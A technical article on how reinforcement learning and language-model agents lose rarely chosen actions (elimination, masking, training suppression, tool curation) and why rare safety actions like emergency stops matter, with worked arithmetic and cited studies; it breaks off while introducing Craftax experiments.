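# Removing rarely chosen actions from AI agents, and the loss of options needed for safety

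## How agents lose actions, and why rarity is a poor guide to importance

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly observes its situation and chooses an action. Its action set is everything it can do at a given moment, such as the legal moves of a game-playing program, the steering and braking commands of a driving system, or the tools a language model can call. Designers often make this set smaller because an agent with fewer options learns faster and has fewer ways to go wrong. Rarely chosen actions are the obvious candidates for removal. Some of them are unnecessary, but others, such as shutting down or braking hard, are rare only because the situations that call for them are rare. An agent without these actions may have no good option when one of those situations arises.

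### Agents, values and tools

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, a number that the designer assigns to outcomes. For example, a robot might collect empty drink cans in an office. Its state at each step is whether its battery is high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or return to its charger. It gains one point for each can and loses three if its battery runs out and somebody has to fetch it. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one complete run from a starting state to an end, such as a single game or shift in the office. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow a given moment. Designers usually multiply a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, where γ is slightly below 1, so that distant rewards count for less.

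The value of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

R(s, a) is the immediate reward, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, V(s′) is the expected return from there, and the sum runs over all possible next states. Going to the charger earns the robot no immediate reward, so all its value comes from the second term, through the better state it leads to. When the battery is high, the robot has no reason to go, and a designer might sensibly leave recharging out of the action set for that state, but when the battery is low, recharging may be the best action. A learning agent estimates these values from experience, and its estimate for a state it has never reached is an extrapolation.

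A language-model agent instead gets its actions from a list of tools written by the developer. Each entry has a name, a plain-language description and a specification of the inputs. Software places these entries in the model's prompt, using a template like the one shown in *Define tools* by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the exchange in five steps. The application sends the model a request along with the tools. The model replies with a call, for example to a weather tool with "Paris" as the location. The application runs the code, sends the output back in a second request, and receives either a final answer or another call. The model only writes requests, and other software carries them out. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the model decides whether to call a tool based on the user's request and the tool's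 description. The list therefore very nearly defines what the agent can do, and a vague description can prevent the model from using a tool almost as effectively as deleting it.

### Why designers shrink action sets

The oldest reason for removing actions is to speed up learning. An agent must try an action repeatedly to estimate its value fairly, and trials of hopeless actions are wasted. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, point out that the full action set of the video game Dota 2 has 1,837,080 entries, most of them impossible at any given moment. On the largest map of their own, much simpler strategy game, the agent must first pick one of 576 squares, of which usually only two hold a unit it can command. Zahavy, Haroush and colleagues (2018), in *Learn What Not to Learn*, consider an action that earns nothing and leaves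 the state unchanged. The number of trials needed to learn its value contains the factor (1 − γ)⁻⁵, which is ten billion when γ is 0.99.

A shorter list of actions also makes wrong choices less likely. A learner that takes the action with the highest estimated value can be misled by errors in the estimates, and the more actions it compares, the more likely it is that one ranks first only because its value was overestimated. Language models have a comparable difficulty with long lists of similar tools, and Anthropic advises developers to merge related operations into fewer, more capable tools. Tool definitions also take up space in the prompt, and OpenAI charges for them as input tokens, the word fragments in which models read text. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* gives the example of an agent connected to five common workplace services, with tool definitions that take up about 55,000 tokens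 before the agent does any work.

Another reason to remove actions is to prevent harm. An agent with no refund tool cannot issue a mistaken refund. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) defines a valid action as one that is both applicable in the current state and safe, so walking into lava, for instance, is not valid. This is a good argument for withholding actions that cause damage, but not for withholding those that prevent it, and some actions do both. For example, braking hard avoids the car in front but risks a collision from behind.

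### Four ways an option disappears

Action elimination is the permanent removal of an action, in one state or everywhere, on the judgement that it is never the best choice. The idea goes back to MacQueen, who proposed it in 1966 for planning problems whose workings are fully known. Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006), in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, extend it to agents that must learn as they go. The agent keeps an upper and a lower estimate of each action's value, and discards an action once its upper estimate falls below the lower estimate of a rival. In the simplest setting, one choice among n options that comes up again and again, the agent tries every surviving option once per round. After t rounds it strikes out each option whose average reward trails the leader's by at least 2α, where

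α = √( ln(c n t² / δ) / t )

Here δ is the chance of error the designer will accept, and c is a constant. The margin narrows as the number of trials grows. An algorithm makes the decision from statistical evidence, and the decision is final because the agent never tries the option again and so never collects the evidence that could overturn a mistake. The guarantee also assumes bounded rewards and an environment whose probabilities stay fixed, so it does not cover an emergency that becomes possible only after learning ends.

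Action masking sets an action's probability to zero only in states where a rule marks it as invalid or unsafe. In an example from Huang and Ontañón, a policy network gives each of four actions a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. Four equal scores give each action a probability of 0.25. If the third action is invalid, the program replaces its score with a very large negative number, such as −100 million, which lowers its probability to practically zero and raises the other three to 0.33. The program checks the rule again in the next state, where the action may be available. Whoever writes the rule decides in advance when to mask an action, using knowledge of the game or machine, and the agent cannot overrule that decision. If the rule wrongly masks an action in some kind of emergency, the action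 will be unavailable every time that emergency occurs.

Training can suppress an action without anyone deciding to remove it. The action stays in the set, but its probability falls towards zero. Suppose that, in the same four-action case with no mask, the agent tries the first action and receives a reward. The usual update raises the first score by 0.75 units and lowers each of the other three by 0.25, although the agent did not try them on that occasion. This matters mainly because a neural network computes its scores for all states with largely the same internal weights, so a change made in one state also affects the scores in others. Zabounidis and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor that ends in a staircase. In the corridor the action "descend" is useless, and every step trains the network to favour moving right. By the time the agent first reaches the staircase, where descending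 is the only way forward, training has already made that action improbable.

The evidence against "descend" is therefore sound, but it comes from states where the action isn't needed. More training could in principle reverse the loss, since the agent can still try the action, but an agent that rarely tries an action rarely receives the reward that would restore it. Masking happens to give some protection. In Huang and Ontañón's example, the masked action receives an update of zero, whereas without the mask the update would have made the action less likely. States where an action is unavailable therefore don't make the agent less likely to choose it in states where it is needed.

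Tool-set curation means choosing which tools a language-model agent sees. A developer may choose by hand, a product team may go by usage statistics, or a retrieval program may select tools afresh for each request. GitHub relied on usage statistics and performance data when it cut the default tools of Copilot, its coding assistant, from about 40 to 13. It put the rest in groups that the model can open. This is a demotion, meaning that the action leaves the default list but stays reachable by an extra step or under a stated condition. Developers usually decide what to demote by how often it is used. Anthropic recommends keeping the three to five most frequently used tools loaded and letting the model search for the others.

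After curation, an agent cannot call a deleted tool until a developer restores it, but it can search for a demoted one. OpenAI's *Tool search* notes that discovery "adds a step and depends on finding the relevant tool". OpenAI's system initially gives the model the name and description of each individually deferred tool, as does the one that VS Code's *Improving token efficiency in GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes for Microsoft's code editor. In Anthropic's system, the prompt at first contains only the search tool and any tools the developer has kept loaded, unless the developer adds a note on what else exists. Without that note, the model has to infer that a suitable tool might exist before it searches. Failing to search wastes a little time in routine work, but in an emergency it could remove the whole benefit of having kept the tool.

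### Invalid, suboptimal and seldom chosen

These routes involve three judgements about an action that are easy to confuse. An action is invalid in a state if the rules or the physical situation prevent it, as when there is no door to open. It is suboptimal if it is possible but another action in that state has a higher Q-value. Zabounidis and colleagues insist on this difference because a designer can often identify invalid actions from the structure of the environment, whereas an agent has to learn from experience which valid actions are poor. An action is seldom chosen if the agent rarely took it across the states it happened to visit, under whatever policy it had. That count does not measure whether the action is valid or valuable in any particular state.

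A little arithmetic shows how much the count leaves out. Let d(s) be the share of its time that the agent spends in state s, and π(a | s) the probability that its policy takes action a there. The overall frequency of the action is

f(a) = Σ d(s) π(a | s)

summed over all states. Now take two actions. The agent picks the first with probability 1/10,000 in every state, by leftover randomness, and never with any benefit. It picks the second with certainty in one dangerous state that takes up 1/10,000 of its time, and nowhere else. Both have a frequency of 0.0001. A designer who removes everything below 0.001 loses both, and nothing in the usage figures would have told them apart. The figures are less informative still after suppression, when an action can be rare because training pushed it down before the agent reached the state that needed it.

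The literature does not always distinguish between suboptimal, invalid and unlikely actions. Within a few pages, Zahavy and colleagues describe their method as eliminating "sub-optimal" actions, predicting "invalid" actions, and restricting the agent to the "most likely" actions. They test it on Zork, a text adventure in which the player types commands and the game rejects senseless ones, for instance by replying that there are no trees to climb. A second network learns to predict these rejections and passes a shorter list of actions to the network that plays. Mixing the terms does no harm in their formal treatment, because they assume that no invalid action belongs to any optimal policy. The same cannot be assumed of unlikely actions, so removing them could remove one that an optimal policy needs. Zahavy and colleagues also allow the rejection signal to be right only on average, and remark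 that a conversational agent should avoid a sentence that 90 percent of listeners fail to understand. That is reasonable for small talk, but much less so if the sentence is a warning and the agent has no other way to reach the remaining 10 percent.

### Redundant actions and insurance actions

Counting how often an action is used doesn't show whether another action could replace it. Suppose a car has two horn buttons on the steering wheel and a hand-operated emergency brake that works independently of the pedal. Even if the driver presses the left horn button every day, it could be removed without loss because the right one does the same job. The driver may never pull the emergency brake while moving, but if the pedal fails, no other control will work as well.

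The left horn button is a redundant action. It can be removed without loss because, in any situation the agent may meet, another available action does as well. The emergency brake is an insurance action, meaning that it is seldom worth choosing but its absence causes a large loss in some rare situation. Frequency of use is a misleading measure of how much either action matters.

Both labels depend on which other actions are available and which situations are considered. Each horn button is redundant only while the other remains, so a designer who tests them one at a time and then removes both leaves the car without a working horn. Similarly, a special tool for running a program's tests is redundant if the agent can type the equivalent command in a terminal, but not if someone later removes the terminal for security reasons. The emergency brake is also redundant over a set of journeys in which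 the brake pedal always works, so a designer who tests only such journeys will find no reason to keep it.

A designer therefore needs to know the need rate, which is how often situations arise in which the action is clearly better than every alternative, and how much is lost when the action is missing. Usage figures are at best a rough estimate of the need rate, and they don't measure the loss. The practical question is how a designer can tell, before the agent goes into service, whether removing a rarely chosen action only reduces clutter or takes away protection the agent may need.

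## Theory: when an action can be removed without loss

### The confidence-bound rule

A designer who wants proof that an action is useless can turn to the elimination rule of Even-Dar and colleagues. In its full form, the rule works state by state and drops action a in state s when

U(s, a) < max L(s, b)

where U and L are the upper and lower bounds on an action's value, assuming the best possible choices afterwards, and the maximum runs over the alternatives b. Suppose the can-collecting robot's trials put the value of waiting between 2 and 4 and the value of searching between 4.5 and 7.5. Searching is then better even if the truth lies at the least favourable end of both ranges, and the robot can stop considering waiting in that state.

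Each bound includes a margin for the limited number of trials:

Vmax √( ln(c t² |S| |A| / δ) / N(s, a) )

Vmax is the largest possible return, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, t is the number of steps taken so far, and N(s, a) is the number of times action a has been tried in state s. As before, δ is the accepted chance of error and c is a constant. An action with few trials has a wide margin and therefore a high upper bound. An untried action has an unlimited margin, so the rule cannot drop it. Pruning by usage statistics instead treats a small number of trials as a reason to remove an action. Deep-learning versions, such as that of Zahavy and colleagues, cannot count visits to every state and have to estimate the margin in other ways.

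*Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Bounds for Tabular MDPs via Adaptive Multi-Step Bootstrap* (2021) gives a short proof that a rule of this kind is sound. If all the bounds are correct, a dropped action's true value is at most its upper bound, which is less than some lower bound, which is at most the value of the best action. The dropped action is therefore worse than the best one. Even-Dar and colleagues prove that all the bounds hold at once, for every state, action and time, with probability at least 1 − δ. If two actions are tied for best, the rule keeps both, since neither is strictly worse than the other. Because the rule removes only strictly worse actions, the best achievable value stays the same in every state.

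All of this concerns values in the problem as the designer modelled it. Suppose the description of a car's state leaves out whether the brake pedal works, so that both cases merge into one state. The agent then learns a single value for pulling the emergency brake, averaged over many moments when the pedal works and very few when it doesn't. That average is low, and the rule can correctly conclude that the action is suboptimal in the merged state. The reward can also leave out something important. If a delivery robot earns points for speed and loses none for injuring people, stopping for a pedestrian is suboptimal under that reward, and more data won't change that.

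A stricter rule can allow for uncertainty about the dynamics. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) considers problems in which the designer knows which transitions can occur but not their exact probabilities. Its rule removes an action only if the action's best-case value is lower than the state's worst-case value. The worst-case value assumes that the agent plays well but the transition probabilities are the least favorable the model allows. A removed action therefore cannot be optimal under any of the allowed probabilities. With this rule, a poor estimate of how often the pedal fails would not cause the designer to remove the emergency brake, provided that the model includes pedal failure.

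Better algorithms cannot make up for missing data. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) proves this with pairs of environments that differ only at the end of a long chain of events. In one environment, the last state has no safe action, so the action that starts the chain is unsafe. In the other, the last state has one, so every earlier action in the chain is safe too. Any rule that rarely eliminates the first action by mistake must observe the end of the chain often enough to tell the two environments apart. If one trial in 10,000 gets that far and the rule needs ten such observations, it needs about 100,000 trials. *Greedy Is Enough* (2026) similarly shows that when a language-model agent has tried a useful tool too few times, no statistical method can distinguish the tool's effect from zero.

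### Removal cost and the range of situations

The elimination rule asks whether an action is ever best. A designer may also accept a small loss, and then needs to measure it. Let u(a, x) be the value of action a in situation x, and let D be a distribution that gives the probability of each situation. The best achievable value with action set A is

V(A) = E[ max u(a, x) ]

where the maximum runs over the actions in A and E is the average over situations drawn from D. The removal cost of action a is V(A) − V(A without a). *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) uses the same difference to measure the loss from keeping only a subset of a large action set.

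Removing an action can't help a perfect chooser, because it could ignore any action it didn't want. Real agents choose imperfectly and can benefit from a shorter list, so the designer has to weigh that benefit against the loss from removing the action.

Suppose an agent needs its emergency stop in 1 episode in 10,000, and the stop then averts a loss of 10,000 points. Removing the stop gains 0.5 points in every episode, perhaps because the agent no longer stops by mistake, but loses an average of 10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 point per episode. Removal therefore lowers the average result by 0.5 points, even though the agent does slightly better in 9,999 of the 10,000 episodes and catastrophically worse in only one.

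The answer depends on D. The saving exceeds the expected loss only if the need rate is below 0.5/10,000, or 1 in 20,000. On a quiet site where the need arises once in 50,000 episodes, removing the stop has an expected loss of 0.2 and a net gain of 0.3. On a busy site with one emergency per 1,000 episodes, removing the same stop has an expected loss of 10 and a net loss of 9.5. The expected loss from removal is therefore meaningful only for a stated range of situations, and moving an agent from the quiet site to the busy one requires a new calculation.

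Even a proven bound on the average can leave room for a disaster. *Learning to Reason as Action Abstractions with Scalable Mid-Training RL* (2025) studies how to prune a large set of possible actions using a sample of tasks. It proves that, with high probability, the average loss over the task distribution is at most

ε(1 − σ) + σ/(1 − γ)

Here ε is a small tolerated loss, σ bounds the share of tasks on which the loss may exceed ε, and 1/(1 − γ) is the largest loss possible on any task. With ε = 0.01, σ = 0.0001 and γ = 0.99, the average loss is at most about 0.02. But the loss may be as high as 100 on one task in 10,000, and if those tasks are the emergencies, a small average loss does not make the agent safe.

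The answer also depends on attitudes to risk. A certain loss of 1 point and a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing 10,000 have the same average, but few people responsible for a dangerous machine would consider them equal. One alternative measure is the average result over the worst thousandth of episodes. At the quiet site, emergencies make up 2 percent of those episodes, so removing the stop lowers this measure by about 200 points, although it raises the overall average by 0.3. A designer who cares only about the worst case would count the loss as 10,000 points for any need rate above zero. The designer cannot determine from the data which measure is right, and so should choose one before looking at the results.

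### How easily a test misses a rare need

Suppose the designer doesn't know the need rate and runs 10,000 test episodes without the emergency stop. The chance that none of them contains an emergency is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37

| Emergencies in the test | Probability | Measured effect of removal, per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | +0.5 |
| 1 | 37% | −0.5 |
| 2 | 18% | −1.5 |
| 3 or more | 8% | −2.5 or worse |

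So more than a third of such tests would show a gain of 0.5 in every episode. The variation between episodes would give no warning either, because only the emergency causes large losses. If a designer tests ten actions like this one, each needed in a different kind of emergency, then on average between three and four will look harmless to remove, and the designer will remove them because the emergencies that require them never occurred in the tests. With only 1,000 episodes per test, the chance of missing a given emergency rises to 90 percent.

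A run without emergencies does still limit how common they can be. If the need rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a need is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms and using ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who reported operations with no complications, and suggested using it when there are more than 30 cases.

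After 10,000 uneventful episodes, then, the need rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. The removal cost could be as high as 3 points per episode, which is six times the saving. To bring the upper bound on the cost down to the saving, the designer needs at least

n = 3 × loss / saving = 3 × 10,000 / 0.5 = 60,000

episodes without a need. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the chance of getting through that many without an emergency is only about 0.25 percent, so a test of this length would very probably expose the mistake.

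The bound applies only to conditions like those of the trials. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to the evidence on drug safety, drug regulators require the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in trials, and the rule can also be applied to subgroups of patients. A designer can treat night driving as a subgroup too. If only 200 of 10,000 test episodes were at night, the bound on the need rate for night driving is 3/200, or 1.5 percent, rather than 3/10,000.

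An upper bound is also the wrong number for calculating an average loss. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent for X-ray images that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 percent on the risk, although the older agent caused such reactions in only 0.15 percent of patients. The paper instead starts from a prior, a distribution that expresses beliefs held before the trial, and updates it with the results. With a prior based on the older agent, the estimated risk for the next patient is 0.022 percent.

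They also warn that priors meant to express ignorance can disagree sharply when an event has never occurred. For the emergency stop, one standard prior treats all need rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After 10,000 uneventful episodes, it gives an expected need rate of about 1 in 10,000 and puts the loss from removing the stop at 1, so the designer should keep it. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives about half that rate from the same episodes, which makes the loss almost exactly equal to the saving. Outside knowledge, such as accident records or component failure rates, could help decide between these answers, and a designer who has any should use it.

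### Why one-at-a-time tests mislead

Backups raise the same problem as the car's two horn buttons, with more at stake. Suppose the machine has two emergency stops, a software command and a switch that cuts the power, and either one prevents the whole loss. Removing one loses no points while the other remains, but removing both loses 1 point per episode on average, and 10,000 points when the emergency happens.

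The difficulty is general. *Hitting the High Notes* (2020) proves that an expected maximum such as V(A) is submodular, which means that an extra option adds less to a large set than to a smaller set contained in it. It follows that

cost of removing a and b together ≥ cost of removing a + cost of removing b

where each single cost is measured against the full set. Adding up the results of separate tests can therefore understate the cost of a joint removal, and never overstates it. With ten candidates for removal there are 1,023 possible combinations, too many to test in most cases. Removing one action at a time and measuring the next removal against the set that remains avoids the trap, because once the software command has gone, the power switch has a removal cost of 1.

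This inequality assumes that the agent makes one choice in each situation, so it may not hold for actions that work only in sequence. If an agent must unlock a valve before it can close it, removing either action loses as many points as removing both, and the separate losses add up to twice the joint loss. Backups can also fail. If each emergency stop independently fails 1 percent of the time, removing one loses about 0.01 points per episode instead of zero. That is far less than the saving of 0.5, so removing one stop could be reasonable, but removing the other would then lose another 0.99 points.

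*Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) allows an action to be removed because a better one exists only if the better action remains in the set, or if a chain of verified replacements leads to an action that does. Each replacement must be strictly better than the action it replaces, so two actions cannot each justify removing the other. Two identical stop actions would therefore both stay. The paper also always permits keeping an action when the comparison is unresolved. An unnecessary action may make later calculations harder, but it does not invalidate a finding that no safe policy exists.

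### Safe sets: a criterion without probabilities

All the calculations so far need probabilities, which are hardest to estimate for rare emergencies. Probabilities are not needed for shielding, in which a program called a shield blocks an agent's unsafe actions during learning and use. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield by treating safety as a game between the agent and its environment. The agent wins if it never enters a forbidden state, and the winning region is the set of states from which it can guarantee this, whatever the environment does within the limits of the model. The shield permits every action that is certain to keep the agent in this region and blocks the rest.

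An action passes the resulting test for removal if, without it, every state in the safe region still has at least one permitted action that leads to another state in the region. The agent can then always take another safe step. To check this, a designer can list all states that are not forbidden and cross out any from which no remaining action is certain to lead to a state still on the list. Crossing out one state may leave another without such an action, so the designer repeats the process until nothing changes.

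For example, a robot is in a corridor that is either clear or blocked by a person. It can drive or stop, and driving into a blocked corridor causes a collision. With both actions available, both states are safe. Without the stop, the blocked state is unsafe because it has no safe action. The clear state is then unsafe too, because driving may lead to a blocked corridor. This holds whether people step out in half of all corridors or in one in 10,000. If the robot could also creep forward so slowly that nobody ever ended up in its path, the clear state would stay safe without the stop, but the robot would have to creep all the time.

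Safe action may have to begin long before any visible danger. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which must slow down well before the edge. Their other example is a water tank that holds 100 litres. Its valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and must stay open for at least three seconds once opened, and at times there may be no outflow. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since another 6 litres could arrive before the valve can close. It also forces the valve open when the level gets too low, so an action that usually looks optional becomes compulsory.

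The criterion applies to the whole remaining set, so it also rules out the mistake with the two emergency stops. The designer can delete either stop, but deleting both leaves no safe action in the emergency state. The criterion doesn't require the designer to keep every safe action. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) distinguishes an ordinary shield, which only has to ensure safety, from the most permissive shield, which allows the largest set of actions in each state. A designer can remove the actions that only the most permissive shield allows without losing safety, though the agent may earn less reward.

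The guarantee holds only if the environment behaves as the model allows. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the agent wins by definition if the environment does something the model excludes, so the shield does not guard against it. If a faulty valve let in 3 litres a second, a tank that held 93 litres when the valve opened could receive 9 more in 3 seconds and overflow. The designer still has to anticipate such a fault, but no longer has to estimate how often it occurs.

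The criterion also doesn't help once the agent has left the safe region. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that no strategy can guarantee from there that the agent will meet its specification. A car that is already too close to avoid a collision is outside the region, yet braking still reduces the force of the impact. A designer who protected only guaranteed safety might see no reason to keep the brakes available at that point. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) offers a method for cases where safety can't be guaranteed. Its shield compares the available actions by their probability of satisfying the safety requirement and blocks those that fall too far short of the best. This brings probabilities back in, but the safest action always remains available. For the car, the requirement would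 have to concern the severity of the crash, since every action may be equally bad at avoiding one.

### The value and price of keeping options

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studies a similar problem in economics, where a person first chooses a set of options and later picks one item from it. The person may strictly prefer two sets combined to either one alone. Suppose a coat is worth 10 in rain and nothing in sunshine, sunglasses are worth 10 in sunshine and nothing in rain, and both kinds of weather are equally likely. Packing either item is worth 5 on average, while packing both is worth 10. Kreps proves that people with a preference for flexibility behave as if they were uncertain about their future tastes and valued each set by the best choice it would then allow. This way of valuing sets has the same form as V(A).

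The theorem assumes that a set is at least as good as any smaller set within it, so it can't prove that more options are always better. It is still useful here because it doesn't require a list of known dangers. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, extend the theory and note that Kreps later reinterpreted it as a model of unforeseen contingencies. A designer can reasonably want to keep a general-purpose stop without being able to name every event that might call for it.

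Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, add the element of time. In their problem, a society must decide whether to develop a piece of wilderness, knowing that it cannot reverse the development. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the simplest version with two periods, in which the society learns the true benefits at the start of the second. The value of keeping the choice open is

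E[ max(preserve, develop) ] − max( E[preserve], E[develop] )

Suppose development would bring 6 in the second period, while preservation would bring 10 or 0 with equal probability. Committing in advance to the option with the higher average brings 6. Waiting to learn what preservation would bring yields 10 half the time and 6 the other half, an average of 8, so keeping the choice open is worth 2. This value is never negative. It doesn't require any dislike of risk, only that the decision-maker learns something before the final decision. Developing at once is still better if it brings more than 2 extra in the first period.

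Permanently removing an action resembles developing a wilderness, because it gives up the chance to learn as well as the action. A developer who can restore a deleted tool next week keeps the option in Arrow and Fisher's sense, so removing the tool for a trial period can be sensible. But restoring it later doesn't help an agent that needs it within two seconds in an emergency, and the people involved may suffer harm that restoring the tool can't undo.

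One objection is that extra options can slow learning. Even-Dar and colleagues show that, for repeated choices among n options, the number of trials needed to find a nearly best one grows in proportion to n in the worst case, so going from 100 options to 10,000 requires a hundred times as many trials. The increase can be much smaller when only a few options matter and the problem has enough structure to reveal them. According to *Greedy Is Enough*, the data needed to identify k useful actions among M then grows only with the logarithm of M/k. For ten useful actions, the same increase in options multiplies that logarithm by three. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) reports that people also made better decisions when an AI system narrowed the actions available to them.

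Keeping every action is therefore no safer as a blanket policy than removing the rare ones, because an agent with too many options may learn badly or choose the wrong one in an emergency. Demoting an action, by moving it behind an extra step, can sometimes avoid both problems. Suppose that demoting the emergency stop gains 0.4 of the 0.5 points that deleting it would gain, and that the agent then fails to reach it in time in 5 percent of emergencies. Demotion yields a net 0.4 − 0.05 × 1 = +0.35 points per episode, compared with −0.5 for deletion. If the agent fails to reach the stop in more than 40 percent of emergencies, leaving it on the main list is better.

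## Reinforcement learning experiments with masked and suppressed actions

### Learning which actions to drop

The confidence-bound rule can drop an action only after many trials have shown its long-term value. Zahavy and colleagues used faster evidence, Zork's immediate rejections of senseless commands. They turned these rejections into an elimination signal, which is 1 if the agent may drop a command in the current state and 0 otherwise.

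Their action-elimination network learns to predict this signal from the description of the scene and the player's inventory. A simpler statistical model, a linear contextual bandit, takes the features in the network's last layer and estimates the signal for each command, along with a margin of error. The agent drops a command if

predicted signal − margin > ℓ

The threshold ℓ was 0.6. A command with a predicted signal of 0.9 would stay on the list if the margin were 0.4, since 0.9 − 0.4 is below the threshold, and leave it if the margin were 0.2. The margin is wide for a command the agent has rarely tried in similar scenes, which is again a reason to keep it. If the average signal is a linear function of the features, the chance of ever dropping a valid command is at most δ.

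In one part of the game, the agent had to find a troll. The 15 commands it needed were mixed with 200 for picking up objects. With elimination, it did about as well as an agent that started with only 35 relevant commands, and far better than an agent without elimination. In the full game, which offers 350 points, earlier programs had scored 13.5 with about 150 commands and 8.8 with about 500. With elimination, the best scores averaged 39 for a list of 131 commands but only 16 for a list of 1,227, so elimination didn't make up for starting with a long list. The short list came from a tutorial for solving the game, so whoever compiled it knew which commands the player would eventually need, whereas a designer who prunes by usage has no such tutorial.

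Zahavy and colleagues also tested an unreliable signal in a simulated grid of rooms, where it wrongly flagged valid actions up to 40 percent of the time. Eliminating actions still helped unless the signal was almost completely random. The errors averaged out because they varied from one trial to the next. But if a faulty rule rejects the same valid action every time a certain emergency occurs, more trials only reduce the uncertainty around a wrong estimate.

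### Masks and penalties

Huang and Ontañón studied masks that come from the rules of the game, so the agent doesn't have to learn them. They proved that training with a mask still follows a valid policy gradient, so each update moves the network's weights in the direction that raises the masked policy's expected return. In each state, the mask either leaves an action's score alone or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the policy gradient theorem applies. The proof takes the mask as given, so it also holds when the mask forbids an action that the agent needs. In that case, training improves a policy that can't take that action.

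They then compared masks with penalties for invalid actions, in a strategy game where the agent harvests resources and a score of 40 counts as solving the task. Masked agents solved it on all four map sizes and found their first reward within the first 0.1 percent of training. With the best of four penalty settings, agents solved the smallest map, but no setting gave an average score above 1 on the larger ones. Agents trained with the heaviest penalty scored zero even on the smallest map, because they had stopped choosing invalid units but had not learned to harvest anything.

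### How training suppresses an action before the agent needs it

Proving that masked training is sound doesn't explain why unmasked training goes wrong. Zabounidis and colleagues offer an explanation, using the corridor that ends in a staircase. The shared part of a network turns each state s into a list of numbers φ(s), its features. Every action a has its own list of weights wₐ, and its score is

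zₐ(s) = φ(s) · wₐ

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

Training changes the weights according to each action's advantage A(s, a), which is its value minus the average value of the policy's choices in that state. "Descend" achieves nothing in the corridor, so its advantage there is negative, and each update subtracts a multiple of the corridor's features from the weights for "descend". The staircase score uses the same weights. It therefore changes too, by

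Δzₐ(s*) = −η φ(s*) · E[ π(a | s) |A(s, a)| φ(s) ]

where s* is the staircase, η is the learning rate and E averages over the states the agent visits. Suppose the features are (1, 0) in the corridor and (0.8, 0.6) at the staircase. An update that lowers the score for "descend" by 0.1 in the corridor also lowers it by 0.08 at the staircase. If the staircase had the features (0, 1), its score would stay the same.

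Let K be the sum of all these decreases before the agent first reaches the staircase, and n the number of actions. If all actions start out equally likely, then

π(a | s*) ≤ e^(−K) / n

Softmax divides the exponential of one score by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. The decreases multiply the numerator by e^(−K). The denominator can't fall below its starting value, because the changes to the scores add up to zero and the exponential function is convex. With 43 actions, the starting probability is about 0.023, and a K of 5.45 is enough to reduce it to 0.0001.

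The theorem requires two conditions to hold until the first visit. At every visited state, the invalid action must be worse than the best valid one by some margin. The features of the unvisited state must overlap with those of the visited states, so that the dot product in the formula for Δzₐ(s*) is positive. The analysis treats the features as fixed, although a real network changes them as it learns. The bound is exponential in K, but not necessarily in training time, because each decrease has the action's current probability π(a | s) as a factor and so gets smaller as the action becomes rarer.

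Designers often add an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the choice of actions varied. Zabounidis and colleagues prove that a bonus with weight β keeps the probability from falling below

exp( −r_max / (β(1 − γ)) )

where r_max is the largest reward in a single step. At the settings of their main experiment, this guarantee is of no practical use. With β = 0.002, γ = 0.999 and an r_max of only 1, the floor is e^(−500,000).

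The proof also applies to valid actions that are poor choices at every visited state, such as braking hard on an empty road, because it requires only that the action's advantage be negative at those states. A mask that blocks only invalid actions would not stop training from suppressing braking, because braking is valid on an empty road and training there would keep lowering its score. Any network that shares weights across situations could have the same problem, including a language model that training has discouraged from saying "I don't know".

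### Suppression and recovery in Craftax

Zabounidis and colleagues looked for the effect in Craftax, a survival game with nine floors, 43 actions and up to 226 points for achievements such as making tools. Usually only five to eight actions are valid at a time. "Descend" works only if the player is on a staircase down and has killed at least eight monsters on that floor. Otherwise it does nothing and carries no penalty. The researchers trained agents with and without masks for a billion frames, with four random seeds for each.

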